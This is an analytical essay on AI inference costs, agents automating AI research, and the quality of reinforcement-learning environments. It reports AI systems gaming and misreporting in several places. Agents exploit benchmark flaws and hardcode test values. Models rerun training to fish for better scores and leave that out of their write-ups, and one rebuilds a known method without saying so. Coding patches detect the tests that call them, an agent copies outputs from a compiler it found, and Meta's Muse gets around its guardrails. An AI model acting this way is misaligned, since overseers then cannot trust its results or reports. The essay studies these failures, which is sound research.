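A chip generating text often runs far below its peak arithmetic speed because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. To produce each token, it has to read the model's parameters. The tutorial *Memory-Bound Inference* gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes about 4.2 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 238 tokens a second. At that speed the chip uses about a third of 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

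The usual remedy is to serve many users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. With these numbers, arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 300 simultaneous users. But the chip also has to read a separate stored record of each user's conversation, so long conversations, which agents produce all the time, keep the memory busy. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* explains that arithmetic is the limit when the chip reads a prompt, because it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel.

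NVIDIA's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it generates up to 1.9 times as much text with a 70-billion-parameter model, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Memory speed has been falling further behind processor speed for years. Akash Network, a company that sells computing power, cites a 2024 paper by Gholami and co-authors in which chips' arithmetic speed roughly triples every two years while memory speed grows by a factor of only about 1.6. Fast memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

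Lambert expects inference to approach the limit of the hardware. For many workloads, that limit must be the speed at which the chip can read from memory, which even a superhuman engineer can't raise through software. Once the software is close to that limit, further savings have to come from changing the model or the chip. Lambert thinks the easy gains will last only a few years, and that designing chips and models together could later improve efficiency by further orders of magnitude.

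Developers have begun to fit their models to the hardware. In multi-token prediction, a model guesses several tokens ahead and checks the guesses in one pass, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that this cut the cost on NVIDIA's GB300 system from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. This 21-fold saving applies to one demanding speed, 150 tokens a second per user, and the accuracy check used only simple mathematics problems. NVIDIA says its GB300 systems cost up to 35 times less per token than its older Hopper chips, which include the H100. That figure is a seller's best case and combines hardware and software improvements.

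Lambert also thinks flexible GPUs will suit the years of rapid gains, because agents will still be exploring new architectures. A chip built around one architecture loses much of its value if somebody finds a better one. The faster AI automates architecture research, the riskier it becomes to design specialized chips, so his two routes to cheaper models may conflict for a while.

### What agents have sped up so far

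Fan and colleagues had a coding agent handle all the tuning of a training run, starting from recipes experts had already tuned. On four of NVIDIA's own benchmark recipes, the agent raised speed by 7 to 26%. The largest gain was on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, where it raised utilization from 36.4% to 46.0%, mostly by splitting the work differently and switching to a newer kernel. That search used 133 GPU-hours, or about two hours on the 64 chips. However, when the team reproduced the original Llama recipe, they came only within 8% of NVIDIA's published speed, so the true improvement may be smaller. On nine of Amazon's production jobs, the agent's recipes ran 1.7 times as fast on average as the ones Amazon's engineers had tuned. On another public recipe, it found no improvement.

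A change can also speed up a training run by altering the model being trained. One speed setting for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, silently drops tokens when one of those parts is full. The job still finishes normally, so a tuner that checks only for crashes would accept the change. Fan and colleagues use a separate program, outside the agent's control, to reject changes known to alter training and to compare the model's error at the first step. They acknowledge that it could still miss subtler faults.

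*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on a wider range of work, with 16 inference tasks and four training tasks on up to 32 chips. Each agent started from an official recipe and had eight hours to make it faster. A separate job, which never loaded the agent's code, then measured the speed and checked the quality. Of 130 scored results, 86 were more than 10% faster than the baseline. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark on 16 of the 20 tasks. Its median speed-up was 1.33 times, which reduces the cost per token by 25%. This is within the 10 to 30% that Lambert says companies were already saving, but the agent took only about three and a half hours on average. However, the agents had a prewritten procedure for finding bottlenecks and testing changes in the inference tasks, and each agent attempted each task only once.

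Wu and colleagues also estimated how fast the hardware could run each task in theory. The official recipes reached between 2% and 70% of that limit, with a median of about a third. For a typical task, perfect software would run about three times as fast as the official recipe on the same chips with the same model. That speedup would save a lot of money for a company that spends billions on inference, but the company could make it only once.

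Speedups for single kernels are much larger than the speedups they produce in a complete system. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs, sped up some of the kernels used to train Gemini by an average of 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains the difference with Amdahl's law, which implies that the kernels accounted for only about 5% of the training time. In *FastKernels* (2026), which tested five agents for 6,900 agent-hours, kernels that ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation made whole models at most 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

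Agents also exploit flaws in the benchmarks that test their code. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, which the agent got by exploiting the way the benchmark program reused its inputs. The researchers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes models that wrote code for particular test values instead of a general solution, but its larger correction came from changing the baseline. GPT-5.5's kernels had appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software for building models, but they ran at 0.88 times its speed when a common speed setting was switched on in PyTorch.

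Engineers can calculate the fastest time the hardware allows, which most other fields can't do for their own results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses that limit to catch kernels that skip part of the work, since a kernel that beats it can't be doing all of the work. The limit also helps put genuine speed-ups in context. Data Science Dojo, summarizing Anthropic's tests of June 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small model 69.61-fold. If the amount of arithmetic stayed the same, the starting code can't have used more than about 1.4% of the chip's speed, so a training recipe that already reaches 36% can't improve that much.

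Agents can still beat good human work. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), an agent outperformed kernels that engineers had hand-tuned for a production system on both attention operations tested. But people still add something. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites a study of a kernel-writing contest in which agents with human help beat fully autonomous agents on every kernel, although the study doesn't isolate what the humans contributed. These results are consistent with Lambert's "few years", and perhaps with a shorter timeline.

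### How fast prices are falling

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen over three years. The rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, and the price of GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would last. In a 2026 talk in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put the fall at ten to a hundred times within six to eighteen months. The slowest rate in that range, tenfold in eighteen months, is nearly fivefold a year.

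The price of a token has fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that it halves every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with no clear trend for flagships. The models in each price range also keep improving, so customers can buy last year's ability for far less this year, though those who always buy the best model may not save anything.

GPU engineering accounts for only part of the fall in cost. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work. That gain includes improvements in memory and in the systems around the chips, as well as software. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since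 2023. Combined, the two gains cut the cost of running a model by a factor of about 2.6 each year. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods, but it is well short of a fivefold fall, let alone a fortyfold one.

Much of the rest of the fall in cost probably comes from models that need less computation to do the same thing. In August 2026 Willison noted that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion on Artificial Analysis' index. Large models like these often use only part of their parameters for each token, so the saving in computation is smaller than the difference in size, but it could still be far larger than any saving from a better kernel.

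Lambert doesn't say which recent trends the fall in cost could beat. If agents captured the whole threefold gain from better software over three years, it would contribute about 44% a year, which is far too little to beat the fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. To beat it, agents would also have to find better architectures and training data, so his cost forecast depends heavily on his separate forecast that AI will automate this part of pretraining research.

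### More demand for cheaper models

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's consumption of coal, because cheaper steam power had so many new uses. The effect depends on how much usage grows when the price falls. If the price of using a model halves and usage grows to 2.8 times its previous level, spending rises by 40% (0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4). If usage grows to only 1.5 times its previous level, spending falls by 25%. Lambert's prediction that demand will "only increase" would be correct in both cases, but only the first, in which spending rises, is a Jevons paradox.

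Spending has risen while prices fell. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But the models also became much better over those years, and the figures include training as well as inference, so they can't show how much of the growth came from lower prices. Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots. According to the talk on Conffab, a single agent task takes 20 to 100 turns, so a task can cost more even as the price per token falls.

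Lambert thinks the industry's main bottleneck is working out how to direct and deliver agents. His example is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that people can message like a friend, including in WhatsApp. It runs on its own virtual computer, where it can fill out forms, book travel or negotiate a bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. A second agent checks everything it sends to the internet. Lambert thinks Muse's value comes from an understanding of how agents work, without any advance in what the best models can do.

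Meta's AI agent Muse is a good example of demand for a well-designed product. Meta modelled it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Muse had more than 10 million users within two months, about a quarter of them active daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. But it runs on Muse Spark, which Meta calls its most capable model, and the same design might have been useless with a weaker one. The design also has serious flaws. Reuters saw internal posts in which a tester described Muse getting around its guardrails and exposing someone's private photos.

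Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called compute the biggest constraint on launching Muse worldwide, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. Muse also costs more to offer than many of Meta's earlier new products, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Zuckerberg wants to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta doubled its utilization and its chips became 49% better value, Muse would be about three times as cost-efficient. The remaining factor of more than three would have to come from using fewer tokens or a smaller model. Meta's progress by late 2027 will therefore be a useful check on Lambert's cost forecast.

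### Whether cheaper models differ only in degree

Lambert's claim that better engineering won't change the nature of the models is, read narrowly, almost true by definition, because making a model cheaper to run doesn't by itself change the model. A correct kernel performs the same calculation as the one it replaces, and Fan and colleagues reject any speed-up they know would alter training.

But a lab can spend the savings on more computation. Wu and colleagues link their benchmark to recursive self-improvement because faster inference allows more rounds of reinforcement learning on the same budget.

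That extra training looks small compared with the computing power the labs are already buying. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a speed-up of 1.33 times equals about two months of growth, and even the full threefold gain from perfect software would equal only about eight. This supports Lambert as long as budgets keep growing, but efficiency would matter more if they stopped growing.

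Longer reasoning is a better argument against Lambert's forecast. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. New training methods account for some of the difference, but the reasoning models also need many more tokens, and those have to be affordable. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that extra inference gives a model more time to think without making it smarter at each step, and that someone has to pay for it at every use. According to a reply published by Epoch AI, these costs matter at first but probably don't persist, because the price of any given ability falls so fast. If it fell fortyfold in a year, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 next year. That would matter a great deal to most users, but a leading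 lab could already afford $1,000 for an important question, so it would mainly gain the ability to ask more of them.

More experiments could matter most if they led to the new principle of learning that Sutskever thinks can be found. If every experiment had the same small, independent chance of revealing it, running ten times as many would cut the average wait to a tenth. But if agents kept proposing variations on the same ideas, as Lambert expects, the wait would hardly change. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents mostly succeeded with methods engineers already knew, such as reusing stored results or predicting several tokens at once. Those methods were enough for the agents' task of making the models faster, but finding a new principle of learning would require experiments that nobody had thought of.

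## AI systems that run experiments on training methods

Lambert expects AI to automate at least the choice of architecture and data in pretraining by late 2029. Most public tests of AI's ability to do this work use post-training instead, because it takes far less computing power, but the process is much the same. An agent picks data and a method, trains a model, measures the result and tries again.

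### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, and a benchmark on which to improve it. The agent has ten hours on one H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code, training data or settings. It can use any method, as long as it doesn't train on the benchmark's test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. The 28 tasks pair each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct commands for other software).

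In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B at writing short Python programs. The base model failed all 20 problems in a first check. The agent looked up a public collection of exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything that overlapped with the test and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out with four hours left, so the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples. After it fixed a missing configuration file, the model scored 28.7% on the test. With 48 minutes to go, the agent trained it again on up to 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. Opus usage for the run cost $4.62.

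The human baseline is the average score of the finished versions that the models' own developers released, which is 51.1%. The base models score 7.5%. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark in proportion to

1 / (developers' score − base models' score)

so closing the whole gap on any one of the seven adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. More than a third of its gain came from function calling, where it raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%. Some of the rest was probably a matter of format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models score 18.1% without any training, largely because they can see how to lay out an answer.

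Scores then rose quickly. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between 7.5% and 51.1% each system had closed.

| System | When | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Released September 2025 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 17.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reported March 2026 | 23.2% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reported August 2026 | 34.1% | 61% |
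| Claude Fable 5 | Reported August 2026 | 41.8% | 79% |
| Locus, running Claude Opus 5 | Reported August 2026 | 44.7% | 85% |

The August figures come from *Import AI 468* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes all the models in the table. Locus is software that the startup Intology built to turn language models into researchers. Intology says the benchmark's creators verified Locus's result and checked it for cheating. Opus 5 scored more than ten points higher with Locus than without it, within the usual limit of ten hours on one chip for each task. That gain is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.

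Intology also ran a variant without the ten-hour limit, which it calls PostTrainBench+. Locus used more than 4,000 H100-hours on it, compared with the 280 allowed for the whole standard benchmark. Locus scored 51.6%, and its models collectively beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume, 4,000 hours cost $10,000 to $12,000, a trivial sum for a leading lab. Clark guessed that some system would pass the human baseline on the standard benchmark before the end of 2026.

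Scores from November show where the gap remains. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on automating post-training, compares several agents on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% overall, against 44.8% for the developer's version. It beat the developer's version at function calling, by 93.5% to 84%, but lost at creative writing, by 13.6% to 49.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 did better at writing, with 37.2%, but scored only 29% at programming, where Sol reached 56.1%. Part of the trouble with writing may be that a language model marks it, so there is no answer key to learn from. But a language model also marks the health advice, where Opus 4.8 did better than the developer's version.

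### What it would mean to beat the baseline

An agent that scored 51.1% would still not have matched a human post-training team. The agent makes a separate model for each benchmark, and that model can lose its other abilities. The developer has to make one model that handles all seven benchmarks, holds conversations, works in other languages and refuses harmful requests. This difference usually explains the cases where Rank and colleagues found agents beating the official version of a model. For example, one agent trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's general-purpose version scored 67%.

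The agents also had a disadvantage, because they were limited to ten GPU-hours and official post-training takes thousands. It isn't obvious which side the comparison favors overall.

Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at Prime Intellect, discussed PostTrainBench and the limits of recursive self-improvement in *Podcast #21* (2026), on 2 December. Lambert had earlier said that the hard part of post-training is improving a model without making it worse elsewhere. PostTrainBench doesn't measure whether a model gets worse at other things, so an agent could score very well on it and still be unable to do most of what Lambert considers the work of post-training.

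OpenAI has described something closer to the real job. In July it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a "fairly underspecified prompt", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's safety and capability report on its models, doesn't mention Sol's part in the work. It is hard to say how much of the job Sol did without knowing what people decided beforehand and corrected afterwards.

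### Searching for better data and architectures

Data selection is one of the two parts of pretraining that Lambert expects AI to automate. Agents already do a version of it in PostTrainBench, and researchers have built programs to make them do it more systematically. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one called DataMaster. It arranges different ways of finding and preparing data as branches of a tree, so an agent can return to an earlier branch when a later one gives poor results. The branches share a pool of useful resources and a record of what each attempt showed. DataMaster and similar programs have raised scores on PostTrainBench.

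People designed the tree, the pool and the memory. A program like this supplies some of the discipline the agent lacks, such as keeping a record and backing out of dead ends. But once the program exists, anyone can run it a thousand times without further human involvement, so it still counts as automation.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in the shortest time, is a useful public record of changes to architecture and pretraining methods. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses it to compare deep changes with shallow ones. Muon, a deep change that humans invented in October 2024, altered the rule that adjusts the network's weights at each step and cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Four recent improvements are labeled as made with help from AI systems. Kirgis and colleagues also list a large automated search by Prime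 Intellect, in which agents tried many training configurations for the same contest and beat the company's human baseline.

Agents can do the same with image models. The blog post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three AI models altered a neural network to minimize the time it needed to learn to classify small pictures with 94% accuracy. According to the title, Fable 5 was state of the art at both the speedrun and specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

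Small contests like these can mislead, because the best recipe for a small model isn't always the best for a large one. Suppose the removable part of a model's error falls as 1.00 × *C*^−0.05 with one recipe and as 1.05 × *C*^−0.06 with another, where *C* is the computing power as a multiple of what the test run used. The first recipe wins the test by about 5%. The curves cross where *C*^0.01 = 1.05, at about 130 times the test's computing power, and beyond that the second recipe is better. An agent that kept whichever recipe won the small test would discard the one that works better at large scale. Researchers can guard against this by training a series of models of increasing size and watching how the difference changes, but that takes much more computing power than a single test.

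OpenRSI, a research community working with several American universities, is preparing tests on that scale. One sample task, on pretraining models of 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters, takes 18,432 H100-hours per run, or roughly $50,000 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. An agent tuning the speed of a training run can try a setting for just 14 steps. Testing a pretraining recipe takes much more compute, so an agent working on one gets far fewer attempts and has to choose them well. A good result on a test like OpenRSI's would be stronger evidence about Lambert's forecast than another few points on PostTrainBench.

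### Epoch AI's test of invention

In all of these searches, an agent can do well with methods that people already know. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could come up with a method themselves. Epoch AI compared the agents' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

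Epoch AI gave each model a strong existing method as a starting point and asked for a new technique that would score better. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Any technique that improved on the starting point by as much as SDPO did would have scored 100%, even if it was completely different from SDPO.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from something other than the method. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the gain from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques that Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

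The illegitimate part came from rerunning nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results, which both models did. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same method get slightly different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average, even if the method is useless. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own at all.

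Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything carefully, which reduces the benefit of handing over the work. This problem would matter less in a lab that automatically reran every promising result with new random seeds, though checking whether an idea is new would be harder to automate.

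By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. For them, the experiment became a test of execution, and they still didn't match the original score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it didn't match the original score either.

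This result counts somewhat against both Lambert's view that execution has become easy and the expectation of an explosion. The agents already had the idea but couldn't make it work as well as the people who thought of it. Getting a new training method to work involves many small decisions about what went wrong and whether to persist, and Fable 5.1 seems to have made at least one of those badly. Execution in Lambert's sense, writing code that runs on a large cluster, may be getting easy while making a new method work remains hard.

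### Research questions without a score

Epoch AI's agents had a number to improve, but Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents only a question. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character.

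An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on the topic of each of two existing papers, with $3,000 of model use, additional credit for GPUs and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. They gave one an overall mark of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both without hesitation.

AI systems have done better with anonymous reviewers. In 2025, for example, one AI-written paper scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues don't put much weight on such results, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Conference review is also erratic. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors understand the question far better than an ordinary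 reviewer, but they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help. They also proposed research directions that impressed the original authors and closely resembled their own. The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and dropped the ideas when the results were poor. A test on so little data can easily miss a real effect, but the agents presented their negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

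The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to what they had already written. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

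Lambert doubts that AI will speed up either hypotheses or intuition. These two cases support his doubt about intuition but not about hypotheses. The agents were reasonably good at producing hypotheses but bad at judging how much evidence it takes to give one up, which is a large part of what researchers mean by intuition. Some members of the team think this is because the agents lack creativity, and others think the agents settled on a view too early and then couldn't make use of criticism.

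The unspent money also qualifies Lambert's expectation that much near-term progress will come from using more inference-time compute. Locus could use extra computing power to raise its score because it could use that score to decide when to continue. The agents in the Kirgis study could also have continued, but they had no such signal and stopped with papers that fell below their own standard.

### Why agents do well on some of these tasks

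| Test | Is there a fixed score? | Are known methods enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Yes | Yes | Locus closes 85% of the gap to the developers' versions |
| Epoch AI's experiment | Yes | No | 15% of the human method's gain for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No | No | The original authors reject both papers |

Epoch AI's experiment suggests that a common explanation for such differences, whether a computer can check the result, isn't sufficient. Its agents had a score and still found almost nothing. An agent can use a score to see whether its last attempt worked. That is nearly all it needs to choose among known datasets and training methods, because it can try them one after another. If the answer isn't among them, the agent also needs some sense of which unfamiliar idea is worth testing in the next expensive run.

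The tasks also differ in difficulty, which could explain much of the pattern. SDPO worked well enough to be published. Most researchers who set out to invent a training method with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it, and nobody would hear about their attempts. Testing whether agents are especially weak at invention would require giving human researchers the same task, budget and deadline.

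Lambert's forecast for pretraining falls mostly on the favorable side of this divide. Prediction error on held-out text is a fixed score, and labs can search a long list of known architectures and data sources. If automating the research means choosing well from that list, late 2029 looks quite achievable and may even be cautious. But human researchers also add to the list. Muon worked on the current class of models, so an invention like it falls within the scope of Lambert's forecast, or very close to it. If agents make all the choices in 2029 but people still invent most of the options, Lambert and his critics will probably disagree about whether he was right.

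### Small samples and superseded models

Two papers and one training method are very little evidence, so the rejections don't show how often agents fail. Agents that could succeed at half of all research projects like those in the Kirgis study would still fail at two in a row a quarter of the time. The rejections are better evidence of how agents fail, because the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and found the same weaknesses in both projects. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, nearly all of those weaknesses appeared again, which makes it less likely that they came from one model or the software around it.

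Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their views may also have biased the study, in which they both took part. They are known for their position in the debate over RSI and superintelligence, and designing such a study involves many choices. They recruited colleagues with other views and published the reviews, and they would like committed opponents of their position to join the core team next time.

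A more serious objection is that the results come from older models. Kirgis and colleagues published in July, and Epoch AI's main results concern models from the summer. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On PostTrainBench, the share of the gap closed by the best system rose from 36% to 85% in five months. If AI systems improved at open-ended research at a similar speed, the July results would already be badly out of date.

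There is some reason to doubt that it did. According to Owen and Bye, GPT-6 Astra's score in Epoch AI's experiment came mostly from memory, so it is weak evidence of an ability to invent. The write-ups haven't obviously become more candid either. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The tests are also hard to repeat, because each new model may have been trained on the answers to the old ones. Epoch AI needs another invention that the latest models haven't seen. Kirgis and colleagues, who plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, need more unpublished papers and authors willing to spend days on a review.

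### Whether developers can train judgement

Research judgement might be another skill that a model can learn with practice. RSI-Dojo applies this idea to post-training. It generates many post-training tasks that an agent can carry out and records the attempts. A developer can then train a model on those records so that it learns to do the work without a program like Locus or DataMaster to guide it.

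Some of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found seem easy to fix with training. A computer can check whether an agent kept to the page limit, spent the required time exploring or left half its budget unused. It is harder to check whether an agent gave up on an idea too soon, because that requires finding out what would have happened if it had continued.

In principle, a developer could train a model to predict which of two training ideas will work better by running both and rewarding correct predictions. The difficulty is the cost of running the experiments. A run the size of a PostTrainBench task costs at most $30 in chip time, so 10,000 of them would cost at most $300,000. At the size of OpenRSI's pretraining task, 10,000 runs would cost about half a billion dollars. Labs could save some of this money by using records of experiments they have already run. Still, developers can probably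 afford to train a model's judgement about small experiments long before they can do the same for large ones. A model trained on small experiments would still have to learn when their results don't hold at larger scale.

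## Reinforcement-learning environments and the limits of what they teach

Models get most of their practice in RL environments, and the leading labs now buy many of these from outside companies. Lambert writes that countless researchers call much of what the labs buy "frankly crap", although the labs see a clear return on the money. He thinks the faults can be fixed, so he counts better environments among the easy gains still to come. It is less clear whether these would make AI good at more things, or only better at tasks a computer can already grade.

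### One coding task from start to finish

A typical coding task starts with a copy of a real software project at one point in its history and a written request for a change. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,000 tasks like this for *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. The model works at a command line inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can't damage anything. It reads the code, edits files, runs whatever tests it thinks of and decides when it has finished.

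The grader then runs two sets of tests. One set checks the requested change. The model never sees these tests, which fail on the original project and pass on the task author's own solution. The other set checks that everything that worked before still works. The reward is

(share of the requested checks passed) × (1 if all the old behavior still works, otherwise 0)

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0.

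The model attempts the same task eight times, and the training program compares the attempts. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 0 and four earn 0.5, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The update makes everything the model wrote in the better attempts slightly more likely and everything in the worse ones slightly less likely. A pointless step in a good attempt therefore gets the same credit as the crucial one, and the useful steps stand out only over many attempts.

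If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With a simple pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of *q*, this happens with probability

*q*^8 + (1 − *q*)^8

which is 43% when the model succeeds one time in ten and 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. Partial credit reduces the waste, because attempts that all fail can still differ in how much they got right. But an impossible task or a trivial one teaches nothing under either scheme. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter early in 2026, heard that buyers want the model to solve a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, and may discard the task once the rate reaches about 70%. Each task is therefore useful only for a while, and suppliers have to keep making harder ones.

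### What goes wrong

The tests used to grade coding tasks can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. When OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs, it found that at least 59.4% reject correct solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites that audit and measures the opposite error. He asked Claude models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran each patch beside the correct fix to compare their behavior. One patch changed its behavior when it detected that the test functions were calling it. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so a grader that is good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor.

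Those models had been asked to cheat, and the rate in ordinary training is much lower. Rajan also examined 873 attempts that a university project had used to train a coding agent after they passed their tests. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. Estimates across three model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, though no person checked the labels.

Agents also find answers that developers have accidentally left accessible. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 147 environments and audited its attempts every few days. They repaired 114 environment repositories. Sixty of these had leaked some form of the answer, often in the feedback after a failed attempt, and 34 had misgraded work or contained broken tasks. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler. One agent found a working compiler in the sandbox, ran it on the practice programs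 and stored the outputs in a lookup table. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. In another environment, the team deleted the solutions from the projects' version history, but agents in 24 of 66 sessions then downloaded the code from GitHub.

Even an environment with a reliable grader can be a poor copy of real work. Many suppliers build imitations of websites and office software for agents to practise on, but one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most of them produce buggy, AI-written websites that aren't useful. A perfect imitation of Excel would still show only whether the agent made the pivot table in its instructions, while much of the work in an office is finding out which table somebody needs.

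Nearly all of this evidence comes from open environments and benchmarks, because commercial ones are private. It shows that these faults are common in the ones outsiders can inspect. The products Lambert complains about could have fewer faults, since customers pay a lot for them, or more, since hardly anyone can inspect them.

### Why laboratories buy them anyway

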